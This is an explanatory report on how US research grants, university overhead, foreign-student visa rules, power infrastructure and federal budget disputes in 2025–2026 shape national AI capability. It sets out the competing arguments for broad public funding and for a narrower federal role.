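# Public investment in universities and infrastructure, foreign students, and national AI capability

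## What AI capability is built from, and where governments come in

A country's AI capability is its ability to build, run and use advanced AI systems. Private companies do most of the building, but they draw on things that governments pay for or control, including university research, the training of scientists, power lines, transport links and visas for foreign students. People disagree about how much those public contributions still matter now that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. The dispute gained practical importance in the United States in 2025 and 2026, when the Trump administration sought deep cuts to research budgets and tightened the rules for foreign students and workers.

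A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by running text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months. Training the most capable models takes researchers, ideas, chips, electricity, data and money.

Chips have the most concentrated supply. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that the world's stock grew roughly 3.3-fold a year from 2022, reaching about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of that capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it, and three firms, two of them South Korean, lead in making the fast memory these chips need. Governments influence this supply mainly by subsidising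 factories and restricting exports.

Data comes largely from the public web, where copyright law governs its use. The research group Epoch AI has projected that developers could use up the stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and some companies now pay for more. Amazon, for example, licensed the *New York Times*'s articles in May 2025. Money comes mostly from investors and from the cash of large technology firms. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the AI Index put American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. That comparison excludes Chinese state spending.

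Ideas can partly substitute for the other inputs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built a model with about 32 billion parameters. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has some 3 trillion. The institute made up much of the difference by cleaning and pruning its training data. Stanford HAI calls the two models comparable on several benchmarks. That is generous, since on its own chart of scores from a high-school mathematics competition the small model gets 78% and Grok 4 about 93%. Still, the small model achieves about five-sixths of Grok 4's score with about a ninetieth of the parameters. Such ideas come from both company laboratories and universities. Companies now release over 90% of notable models, but universities train most of the people who come up with these ideas.

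### From a federal grant to a job at an AI company

When a student from India begins a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, the funding usually starts in Congress. An authorising law sets a funding target for an agency, and a separate appropriation lets the agency spend a sum in a given fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The two amounts can differ widely. Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) reports that Congress had authorised $17.8 billion in fiscal 2026 for NSF, a main federal funder of university computer science. The president asked for $3.9 billion, and the Senate and House committees proposed $9.0 billion and $7.0 billion. An appropriation is not always final. In 2025 the president cancelled $234 million that Congress had set aside as emergency money for large research facilities.

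The agency invites proposals from professors, and outside scientists review them in a process called peer review. A programme officer at the agency then weighs the reviews against the budget and recommends which projects to fund. The award goes to the university, which administers it. Part of it covers direct costs, such as the student's stipend, travel and computing. The rest covers indirect costs, such as buildings, equipment, laboratory safety and accounting. Each university negotiates an indirect cost rate with the government and applies it to most direct costs, leaving out tuition and expensive equipment. At a rate of 55%, a grant with $500,000 of eligible direct costs brings another $275,000 for indirect costs. That is about 35% of the $775,000 total, not 55% as people sometimes assume. Universities regard the payment as reimbursement for facilities they have already built, while critics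 regard it as a subsidy for administration that nobody reviews.

Foreign students on F-1 visas need permission to work in the United States after they graduate. By statute, the visa is for people with a home abroad who come temporarily and solely to study. Immigration officials wrote regulations under that statute that created Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows 12 months of work in the graduate's field. A university official has to recommend it and the immigration service has to approve it, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). Science and engineering graduates can add 24 months, for a total of 36, according to the Harvard International Office's *STEM OPT Guide*. Dartmouth's *About STEM Optional Practical Training (OPT)* lists the conditions for the extension, which include an employer enrolled in the government's E-Verify system for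 checking work permission, a signed training plan and a job directly related to the degree.

Because OPT is set by regulation, the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed a fee of $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later period. Courts can overturn the department's rules, however. In July 2026 it issued a rule to end "duration of status", which lets foreign students stay for as long as their studies last, but a federal judge struck the rule down on 16 November, according to UW–Madison's *Update on the Duration of Status rule change* (2026). The government may still appeal.

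To stay beyond OPT, our graduate normally needs an H-1B visa, which the employer requests. Most private employers share a legal limit of 85,000 new visas a year, 20,000 of them for holders of American advanced degrees; universities are exempt. In March 2026 the government ran the first lottery that favours senior, better-paid workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026). An applicant at the lowest of four wage levels gets one entry and one at the highest gets four, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Immigration service figures reported by the human-resources association SHRM show that employers submitted 211,600 registrations, about two and a half for every visa, and that 71.5% of the people selected held American advanced degrees, up from 57% the year before. The new weighting therefore probably helps a doctoral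 graduate with an AI company's salary. Three years of work permission under OPT also usually give a graduate three tries at the lottery.

A $100,000 fee also applies to H-1B workers who are hired from abroad or have to collect the visa at a consulate, so it would not apply to a graduate who switches status inside the country. The administration renewed the fee in September 2026 although a court had blocked it, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

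The last step is permanent residence, the "green card". Congress allows about 140,000 a year through employment, counting workers' spouses and children, and generally limits the people of any one country to about 7% of the total. Our Indian graduate can expect to wait many years, far longer than a German classmate with the same degree and job, and to renew the H-1B in the meantime.

### From a site to a running data centre

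The physical inputs depend on further inputs, such as electricity. Stanford HAI estimated that AI data centres worldwide had 29.6 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. The estimate is based on the rated power of chips sold, multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other overheads. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and dividing the 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the total capacity gives roughly 580,000 per gigawatt.

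The company first needs land with fibre-optic cable nearby, often water for cooling, and a county or town willing to approve the use. It then asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the load on the hottest afternoon of the year, and list the upgrades that the company must wait for and often help pay for. If the region has too little spare generating capacity, someone has to build more. A new power plant also needs an interconnection study. In much of the country, a regional grid operator oversees this study and determines how the plant would affect the network and how much its owner must pay to reinforce it.

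Transmission lines tend to take the longest to build. Each state on the route generally has to approve it, so a line across three states needs three approvals. A federal commission regulates how customers in different places share the cost. A data centre may take two years to build and a long line ten, and some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on their own land. Investor-owned utilities own most of the American grid and recover their spending through customers' bills, at rates that state regulators approve. In this chain, governments mostly give or withhold permission, whereas in the student's chain they also pay.

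### Why companies might spend too little on research

Federal spending on computer science is tiny compared with private investment. NSF's computing directorate had $989 million in fiscal 2024, about one dollar for every 290 that private investors put into American AI in 2025. People who believe so small a sum can matter rely on an argument that two economists made around 1960 about the kind of research companies will not pay for.

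In a 1959 paper, Richard Nelson argued that basic research is worth more to society than to the company that pays for it. Basic research is done to understand something without a particular product in view, and its results turn out to be useful in unexpected places. A company with a few products can use only some of those results, so it will pay for less research than would be worthwhile for society. Economists call the benefit that reaches people who did not pay a spillover.

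Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect the shortfall. First, research is risky, and nobody can safely insure it, because an inventor with full insurance against failure has little reason to succeed. Second, its results are hard to own. A buyer cannot judge a piece of information before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents don't fully solve this. In Arrow's example, once a metal is found to resist heat, an inventor who tests chemically related metals is also using that discovery, and no patent office could trace every such use. Third, information costs almost nothing to pass on, so any price that rewards the inventor shuts out somebody who could have used it. The shortfall is greatest in basic research, because its output serves only as an input to further invention. A company profits from it mainly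 by keeping it from others, which slows invention in general.

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, should pay. He was much less sure how much it should spend, and could suggest little more than estimating future returns from past ones. He also allowed that a large corporation with many small projects in effect insures itself. This somewhat weakens his first reason in the case of today's AI giants, but does not affect the other two.

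In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his 1959 paper but now thought that "market failure" explains universities badly, because it covers only what companies do poorly, not how scientific communities work. He also gave up the idea that basic researchers take little interest in uses, and put computer science among the fields that seek deep understanding with practical problems in view. Companies have more reason to fund such a field than his original argument implied. Some do fund basic research, for instance to stay in touch with the scientists whose results they need, a motive the economist Nathan Rosenberg stressed, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, reviewed the theoretical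 objections but kept the presumption that markets alone spend too little on research. It put more emphasis on how open research guides and complements companies' own work than on spin-off products.

Arrow and Nelson compared companies' research spending with the level that would be best for society as a whole, but their argument doesn't show that the benefits stay in the country that pays. Engineers in Beijing can read an American paper as easily as engineers in Boston. On this argument alone, a government could cut its research budget and rely on research done elsewhere. The people trained by the research are harder to share between countries, and where they end up depends partly on visas.

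### Three yardsticks, and a refusal to measure

A country can lead in AI models, in its research base or in how widely its people use AI, and the 2026 AI Index puts a different country first in each.

| Yardstick | What the figure counts | In front | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Notable models released in 2025 | United States, 50 | First; China had 30, South Korea 5 |
| Research base | AI publications, citations and patent grants | China | Behind China, though its patents have higher impact |
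| Adoption | Use of AI tools | United Arab Emirates, then Singapore at 61% | 24th, at 28.3% |

The counts of models come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, which keeps growing; the chapter's web page gives Stanford HAI's totals as 59 and 35, almost the same ratio. Epoch AI also includes models for historical importance or heavy citation, so "notable" is a looser test than "frontier", which means the most capable models at a given time. The gap between American and Chinese frontier models looked smaller in the spring of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the leading models as nearly indistinguishable, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that American and Chinese models kept trading places at the top of the rankings. By the end of the year, the strongest public models were American, and the best models that anyone can download were Chinese and some months behind.

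China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, so its lead in research is not only one of volume. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The data track authors and inventors, so some of the fall may reflect companies publishing less. GeekWire notes that AI adoption rises with income per head. The United States is an exception, ranking just ahead of the Czech Republic.

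Some people reject the ranking. Many scientists see knowledge as shared, so that a good paper from Shanghai also benefits researchers in Chicago. People who worry about the dangers of AI argue that governments which think they are racing will excuse carelessness in their own companies and treat any pause as surrender, and that a lead is worth little if it brings forward a system nobody can control. Others ask who inside the country is ahead, since the lead may belong to a few companies and their shareholders while everyone else pays higher power bills. The contest also looks different from the countries that researchers leave. Stanford HAI's charts for 2010 to 2025 show the United States with the largest net gain of AI researchers and India with a steep net loss that eased only towards the end. For people who see it this way, a graduate who takes an American doctorate home to Bangalore is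 not a loss, and a policy that brings more graduates to California and keeps them there harms their home countries in ways that an American measure of competitiveness leaves out.

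## The case for public funding and open recruitment

A broad coalition in the United States wants the government to spend more on university research and let more foreign graduates stay. It includes university associations, economists, immigration advocates and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Its most ambitious proposals came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. Many members of the coalition would gain from these policies, since universities receive the grants and companies hire the graduates. But most of their claims are empirical, so evidence could disprove them.

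### Research that companies use but would not fund

The coalition starts from Arrow's and Nelson's point that companies spend too little on basic research, and supports it with the history of AI. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute to work on speech recognition. According to Mazzucato (2026), in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, their systems came close to human accuracy on a vocabulary of 1,000 words. DARPA went on funding language technology through the 1980s and 1990s, long before phones had voice assistants. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026), in *AI innovation*, a brief for an Atlantic Council commission, trace deep learning and reinforcement learning, the main techniques behind today's models, to federally funded university laboratories. Two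 University of Chicago computer scientists, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann, add the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It depends on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of shapes that scientists had measured over decades.

AlphaFold is the best of these examples, because the program needed the data and no company would have spent decades gathering it to give away. But DeepMind is based in London, and Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto did some of the decisive work on deep learning, partly with Canadian public money. So the history is good evidence that public research mattered to AI, but weaker evidence that a country gets ahead by funding it. In *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng gives the coalition's answer, which is that openly shared research helps the whole world but helps the country that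 produces it more than any other. That is plausible if the researchers stay nearby, which is one reason the coalition cares about visas as well as grants.

MIT president Sally Kornbluth doubts that companies could take over the funding. In *America built the world's greatest research engine. Now it's shrinking* (2026), she asks whose shareholders "would back decades of that kind of open-ended exploration". MIT economist Simon Johnson told MIT News that venture capitalists are drawn to software because they need to make money fairly quickly. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the NSCAI commissioners worried more narrowly that commercial agendas had concentrated research heavily on machine learning. That concentration has produced good results since 2021, though nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced.

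*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that public research attracts private money. Evidence that companies expand their own basic research when the government cuts funding, and publish the results, would count against this. Most economists don't expect companies to make up for the cuts. The Kent Clark Center's *Funding (or Not Funding) Science* reports a 2026 poll of American economists, weighted by their confidence, in which 97% agreed that federal research had paid for itself through higher productivity. Only 6% agreed that a 55% cut to NSF would have no measurable effect on the typical American over ten years. The poll records professional opinion, and academic economists have an interest in the answer. Iván Werning of MIT thought ten years might be too short, because basic research takes 20 to 30 years to reach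 production. Kornbluth also concedes that people may notice no effect for a decade. If they are right, the next few years of economic data can't settle the question, and the evidence has to come from earlier cuts.

### The people the grants train

Research grants also pay for doctoral students. In 2019, 57% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry, according to a survey that NSCAI cites. A company that trained them itself would risk losing them to a rival, so it has less reason to pay for the training than its demand for graduates suggests. Companies also hired 131 AI professors away from universities between 2004 and 2018, while another 90 kept only a part-time university post, and fewer of their universities' students went on to start successful AI companies.

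International students earn 64% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, 57% in engineering and 54% in mathematics and statistics, according to former MIT president Rafael Reif in *America's Coming Brain Drain* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* reports that the number of US-born students in AI doctoral programmes had not risen since 1990. Immigrants founded two-thirds of the top American AI start-ups, according to the think tank Institute for Progress (2025).

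These shares show that American departments now depend on foreign students, but not that Americans would leave the places empty. A department that can recruit from the whole world has little reason to raise its stipends until more Americans apply. A rise in American enrolment where foreign enrolment fell would count against the coalition's case. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a study that supports that case. It found that the longer OPT period for science and engineering graduates increased the number of American students earning degrees in those fields.

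Shen was objecting to the OPT fee that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in October 2026. The proposal has united the coalition. Alonso (2026) reports in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* that dozens of colleges told the department they could not pay the fee. Universities net about $13,700 a year on a foreign master's student, according to research that Shen cites, so a two-year degree brings in little more than a quarter of the $100,000 that three years of OPT would cost. Shen also finds the proposal contradictory, because the department wants a smaller programme but assumes in its forecasts that science and engineering students would take part as before. One outside estimate is that total participation would fall by 23% to 99%, depending on who pays the fee, a range too wide to establish much beyond the direction of the change.

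### Why the parts depend on each other

Public funding and open recruitment are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other. A grant achieves more at a university that can recruit from anywhere, and a gifted student achieves more in a well-funded laboratory. *Federal Research Cuts Threaten U.S. Innovation and Leadership*, from the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, describes how cuts force universities to admit fewer doctoral students. These students also teach undergraduates and keep laboratories running, so the cuts reduce teaching and further reduce research.

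The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have raised NSF's spending on AI by 3%, to $655 million, while cutting mathematics and physical sciences by 67% and biology by 72%, according to the Congressional Research Service. If AI and these fields make each other more productive, protecting AI spending alone would do less for AI than it appears to, because the next AlphaFold may need data or methods from the fields the request would have cut.

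Cutting several complementary inputs to research at once does less harm than the separate cuts added together, although supporters often conclude the opposite. Suppose research output depends on funding multiplied by the number of students, and starts at 100. Cutting either by 20% leaves 80, so the two separate losses add up to 40. Cutting both leaves 64, a loss of 36, because each lost student would have had less funding to work with. Complementarity does strengthen the case for expansion, since raising both by 20% gives 144, a gain of 44 instead of the 40 from two separate increases. It also makes any single cut more harmful than the amount cut would suggest, because the cut lowers the value of everything that remains.

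Cutting several kinds of support at once does more harm than the sum of the separate cuts when one kind can make up for the loss of another. Between 2012 and 2021 the federal share of academic research funding fell from 61% to 55%, as Reif notes in Foreign Affairs, and universities raised their own share from 21% to 25%. That money comes partly from endowments, and foreign master's students add tuition. A government that taxes endowments and turns away fee-paying students while cutting grants therefore takes away money that universities could use to replace the grants. Individual researchers may respond in a similar way, tolerating either thin grants or an insecure visa but leaving when they face both. Comparing departments that lost both grants and foreign students with departments that lost only one would help show which effect is larger. Washington cut research and restricted visas at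 almost the same time in 2025 and 2026, so such comparisons are hard to find.

### What the coalition asks for, and what Congress has paid

Most of the coalition wants Congress to fund research at the levels it set in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, enough to double the agency's budget by 2027. The Congressional Research Service gives the amounts up to 2025, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* gives the 2026 appropriation.

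| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 49% |

The 2023 figure includes about $1 billion of one-off supplementary money. Over the four years, Congress provided $25 billion less than it had authorised. Two other science agencies in the act, the Department of Energy's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also received less than authorised. The combined shortfall for these two agencies and NSF was $2.7 billion in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*.

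NSF's 2026 appropriation was 3% below the previous year's, so these shortfalls do not mean that Congress halved its budget. Congress also refused the far deeper cut that the president wanted. Appropriations have fallen short of authorisations before. A 2002 law authorised $9.8 billion for NSF in 2007, but Congress provided $5.9 billion. The authorised level reflects what supporters of science could get colleagues to endorse when no money was at stake. Actual spending supports a more modest version of the coalition's complaint, since NSF's 2025 budget was only $195 million larger than in 2003, after inflation.

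NSCAI wanted non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. CSIS estimates that the government spent about $3.3 billion in 2025 and concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan still call it a worthy goal.

The NSCAI commissioners wanted a green card, outside the annual limits, for every vetted foreigner with an American science or engineering doctorate and a job offer in the field. They also wanted to double the number of employment green cards. Their report rejected a ban on Chinese students. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the commissioners reasoned that keeping Chinese nationals out of AI study and work would benefit the Chinese Communist Party. In *Building talent and institutional readiness*, written for the same Atlantic Council commission, Ray (2026) proposes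 longer OPT for AI doctorates and a new visa for AI innovators that leads to permanent residence. The *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent* from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue NSCAI's work, would lift the green-card limits only for "exceptional" talent.

The third request is public computing. Academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands, according to a Stanford report quoted by deBlanc-Knowles and Pan. In 2024 NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and data from agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. NSF opened an operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026 as part of making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). A task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but NAIRR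 gets about $30 million a year, roughly a fourteenth of the recommended annual amount. The full sum would let more universities study and test large models, though not train frontier ones.

### Disputes over a budget that did not grow

With $32 billion a year, the coalition would not have had to choose between its priorities, but its members are competing for a tenth of that. In 2021, after the first Trump administration had proposed raising AI spending by taking money from other fields, Schmidt told reporters that the new money had to be extra and was "not coming out of other science budgets", according to Federal News Network. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that if Congress wrote NAIRR into law without funding it, NSF would have to pay for it out of its existing budget.

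Something similar has happened with NSF's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which the CHIPS and Science Act meant to expand with new money. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) compares 2024 and 2026, two years in which Congress gave NSF's research account exactly the same sum. The technology directorate's budget rose from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates, including computing, lost $860 million, or 16%. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of that loss. Researchers who want discoveries and officials who want products had both supported the act on the promise that funding one goal would not take money from the other.

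They also disagree about geography. In The Washington Post's *We need new research hubs* (2019), Johnson and his MIT colleague Jonathan Gruber proposed an extra $100 billion a year of public research, with an open competition to choose the sites of new technology hubs. Their list of 102 candidate cities, headed by places such as Pittsburgh and Rochester, leaves out California, where housing costs too much. They argue that plenty of skilled people live far from the coasts and that spreading the money would spread the good jobs. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan lean towards concentrating funds, at least for individuals. They suggest large awards to leading scientists on the model of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose investigators have won more than 30 Nobel Prizes. Those prizes are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, since the institute picks people who are already outstanding. Congress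 authorised $10 billion for regional technology hubs but had provided only 5% of it by 2024, according to FAS's *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*.

The economists also want taxpayers to get something back, but differ over how. Gruber and Johnson would use some of the rise in property tax revenue around new hubs to pay every legal resident a yearly cash dividend. Mazzucato would have the government take shares in the companies it helps, or attach conditions to its money. She cites 2009, when the energy department guaranteed loans of $465 million to Tesla and $500 million to the solar company Solyndra. Taxpayers bore the loss when Solyndra went bankrupt, but received no shares in Tesla when it succeeded. Supporters of the "abundance" movement, who want government to make building easier, reply that such conditions slow investment. Mazzucato accepts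 that too many conditions would, but thinks AI companies owe something for the research behind their products.

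## The case for private money and a narrower federal role

The coalition's opponents rarely dispute that research matters, but they doubt that sending more federal money to universities is still a good way to get it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has made their case most fully in *Science* (Kratsios 2026), where he set out to update *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report behind the American system of research grants. He accepts that government must pay for basic research that markets neglect, but he wants officials to set national goals, fund other kinds of organisations as well as universities, and leave more of the work to companies. Terence Kealey, a British biochemist and former head of the University of Buckingham, goes much further and thinks science would do well without government money.

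### Research that companies already fund

American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, according to Kratsios, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. The gap is wider in American AI, where private investors put in about 87 times as much in 2025 as CSIS estimates the government spent. Much of the private money buys chips and buildings, so the two sums are not strictly comparable, but adjusting for this would not close the gap.

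Arrow and Nelson accepted that companies would pay to develop products, which is where most corporate research money goes. Kratsios's more relevant evidence is that companies' spending on basic research has also grown quickly for two decades. Business now rivals universities in performing basic research in the United States, and rivals the federal government in funding it. He adds that corporate laboratories produced both the transistor and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a better example than the transistor, because Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, belonged to a regulated telephone monopoly that could recover research costs from its customers.

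Kealey disputes Arrow's premise that research results cost almost nothing to pass on. He argues that only people who do research themselves can understand and use what others publish, so companies hire scientists and let them publish to keep exchanging knowledge with other researchers. Suppose research costs a company 10, and every other company that does research gives it knowledge worth 2. If outsiders could use that knowledge free, nobody would pay the 10. But if only active researchers can use it, a company gains by joining once more than five others have. With fewer than five, joining loses money, so nobody wants to go first. Kealey and the economist Martin Ricketts concluded in a 2014 paper that the problem for science is reaching a critical mass of researchers, rather than free riding.

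Some evidence supports this. The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues found in 1981 that copying a new product cost about 65% as much as developing it. Copying was therefore far from free, but it was still about a third cheaper, and the finding concerns products rather than scientific papers. Kealey also points out that Britain and the United States grew rich in the nineteenth century with little public science, and that American income per head has grown at about 2% a year both before and after Washington began funding research heavily in the 1940s. The steady growth rate is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what growth would have been without the funding.

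### Whether public money buys less than it did

Kratsios thinks the yield of research has fallen. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research has dropped about eighty-fold since 1950. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress clearly takes more money and researchers than it used to, but these are mostly measures of corporate research, so federal bureaucracy can't be the main cause. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who calculated the transistor figure, also found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per head growing at a constant rate, which supports the coalition's argument more than Kratsios's. Kratsios himself writes that federally funded science still earns a high return.

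Kratsios has better evidence about how agencies hand out money. Between 1991 and January 2025 the government added at least 270 requirements to research grants, and scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. That share rose only from 42% in a 2005 survey of university researchers to 44% by 2018, so the burden is heavy but did not grow as fast as the rules. The average age at which scientists first won a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, rose from 36 to 42 between 1980 and 2008. Kratsios also cites research showing that when a star biomedical scientist dies unexpectedly, outsiders move into the field and their papers are unusually likely to become highly cited. That suggests established scientists keep newcomers out, perhaps without meaning to. However, this evidence comes from medicine,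 and computer science has younger leaders and publishes much faster.

Delay matters more in computing. Fortune (2025) reported that Kratsios wanted prizes and fast grants because an application to NSF can take a year, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. His report also proposes larger, longer grants to individuals and "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others dislike. Most scientists would welcome some of these changes.

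These reforms give officials more discretion, and critics worry about who will use it. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, describes an August 2025 order that requires senior political appointees to review grants. It also notes that the president dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board in April 2026. MeriTalk reported that Representative April McClain Delaney worried at the hearing that money would go to people connected to the administration instead of to the best science.

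### The argument over indirect costs

The administration has tried harder to change overhead payments to universities than any other term of federal funding. Major universities negotiate overhead rates as high as 50% to 60% of eligible direct costs, and Kratsios puts the effective average at NIH-funded institutions above 40%. The same institutions often accept 10% to 15% from private funders. Kratsios concludes that part of the federal payment supports administrators, and he wants to redirect that money to scientific infrastructure.

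In February 2025 NIH announced a flat overhead rate of 15% for every university. It said that $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on grants in 2023 went to overhead, and that the cap would save more than $4 billion a year. The energy department, NSF and the defence department announced similar caps within months. Universities and states sued, and federal courts blocked all four. At a university with a 55% rate, the cap would have cut overhead on a grant with $500,000 of eligible direct costs from $275,000 to $75,000, reducing the total by 26%.

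The comparison with private funders is a fair challenge. Universities answer that foundations let them bill some overhead as direct costs, and that foundation grants are small enough that they can cover the shortfall. If the second answer is right, federal grants indirectly help pay for the foundations' projects.

The charge of administrative bloat fits the rules less well, because since 1991 the government has limited what it pays universities for administration to 26 percentage points of the overhead rate. More than half of a 55% rate therefore pays for buildings, equipment and utilities, which for an AI laboratory usually include power and cooling for its computers. Universities have to pay for any further growth in administration themselves, and some of that growth comes from the 270 requirements that Kratsios counted. A flat 15% rate would cut funding for the infrastructure he wants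 to protect as well as for administration. In 2025 university associations proposed instead tying more of the overhead to each project's actual costs.

### Permits, land and data

The administration thinks government helps most by doing what companies can't do for themselves, such as issuing permits. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is based on the premise that the private sector will lead and government should remove obstacles. The plan directs agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to limit AI funding for states whose own rules might waste it. It would exempt routine data-centre work from detailed environmental review, put more projects through a faster federal permitting process, and offer federal land for data centres and their power plants. An accompanying order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits for data-centre projects costing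 at least $500 million, according to TechTarget.

These measures do not touch the state and local approvals that data centres and power lines also need.

Although the plan emphasises deregulation, the administration still wants public research, with more of it aimed at AI. The White House wants automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, and long-term support for organisations built around a single scientific problem. Grant reviewers would give credit to applicants who had released good datasets. For academics who can't afford long contracts with cloud companies, the plan proposes a market in computing time, like the markets for oil or grain, and continued work on NAIRR, the shared national computing resource.

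Its largest project of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which the president launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it because its national laboratories own many of the country's largest supercomputers and scientific instruments. The order directs the department to connect these machines with AI models and federal datasets on one platform, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. According to the House Science Committee, the department signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and charities in December 2025 and published 26 scientific challenges two months later. Congress had already provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI.

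Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* noted that the mission began without a defined budget. In *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, Kratsios (2026) reported that the energy department and eight other agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026. He did not say how much of that was new money or over how many years the agencies would spend it. The goal of doubling productivity will be hard to check because scientists have no agreed measure of it.

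### What the fiscal 2027 request would keep

The administration's budget shows its priorities more precisely than its reports do. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $4.0 billion for ordinary spending, 55% less than the agency planned for 2025. The priority topics in the table cut across NSF's directorates, so the topic and directorate figures overlap.

| Part of NSF's budget | 2025 plan ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
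|---|---|---|---|
| *Priority topics* | | | |
| Artificial intelligence | 965 | 655 | −32% |
| Quantum information science | 365 | 231 | −37% |
| Biotechnology | 413 | 249 | −40% |
| Advanced materials and manufacturing | 579 | 176 | −70% |
| *Directorates* | | | |
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | 618 | 350 | −43% |
| Geosciences | 1,021 | 426 | −58% |
| Computing | 933 | 346 | −63% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 1,548 | 515 | −67% |
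| Biology | 795 | 225 | −72% |
| Engineering | 738 | 185 | −75% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 150 | 0 | −100% |

AI and quantum research would lose about a third of their funding, though AI's share of the agency's ordinary spending would rise from 11% to 17%. Before this request came out, Kratsios said AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent, according to PYMNTS. The administration did request the same amount for AI at NSF in 2026 and 2027, but NSF had planned to spend $965 million in 2025, so the steady request amounts to a large cut. Manufacturing, which the administration also calls a priority, would lose more than biotechnology and nearly as much as the fields with no special status. Polar research would lose only 13%, and NSF also wants $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

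The request also conflicts with Kratsios's report in places. He recommends expanding NSF's graduate fellowships, which stay with the student instead of the professor, but the request would cut them by 43%, to $247 million. NSF expects to support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200, and to fund 7% of research proposals instead of 18%. The reforms would have to more than double a young scientist's chance of getting an unusual idea funded just to offset the drop in the funding rate.

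Supporters of the request reply that companies could make up the difference. The $4.8 billion reduction from NSF's 2026 budget is less than 1% of what American companies spend on research and development each year, so they can clearly afford to replace it. Arrow's argument, however, was about whether companies would want to.

### Whether AI can advance while other sciences shrink

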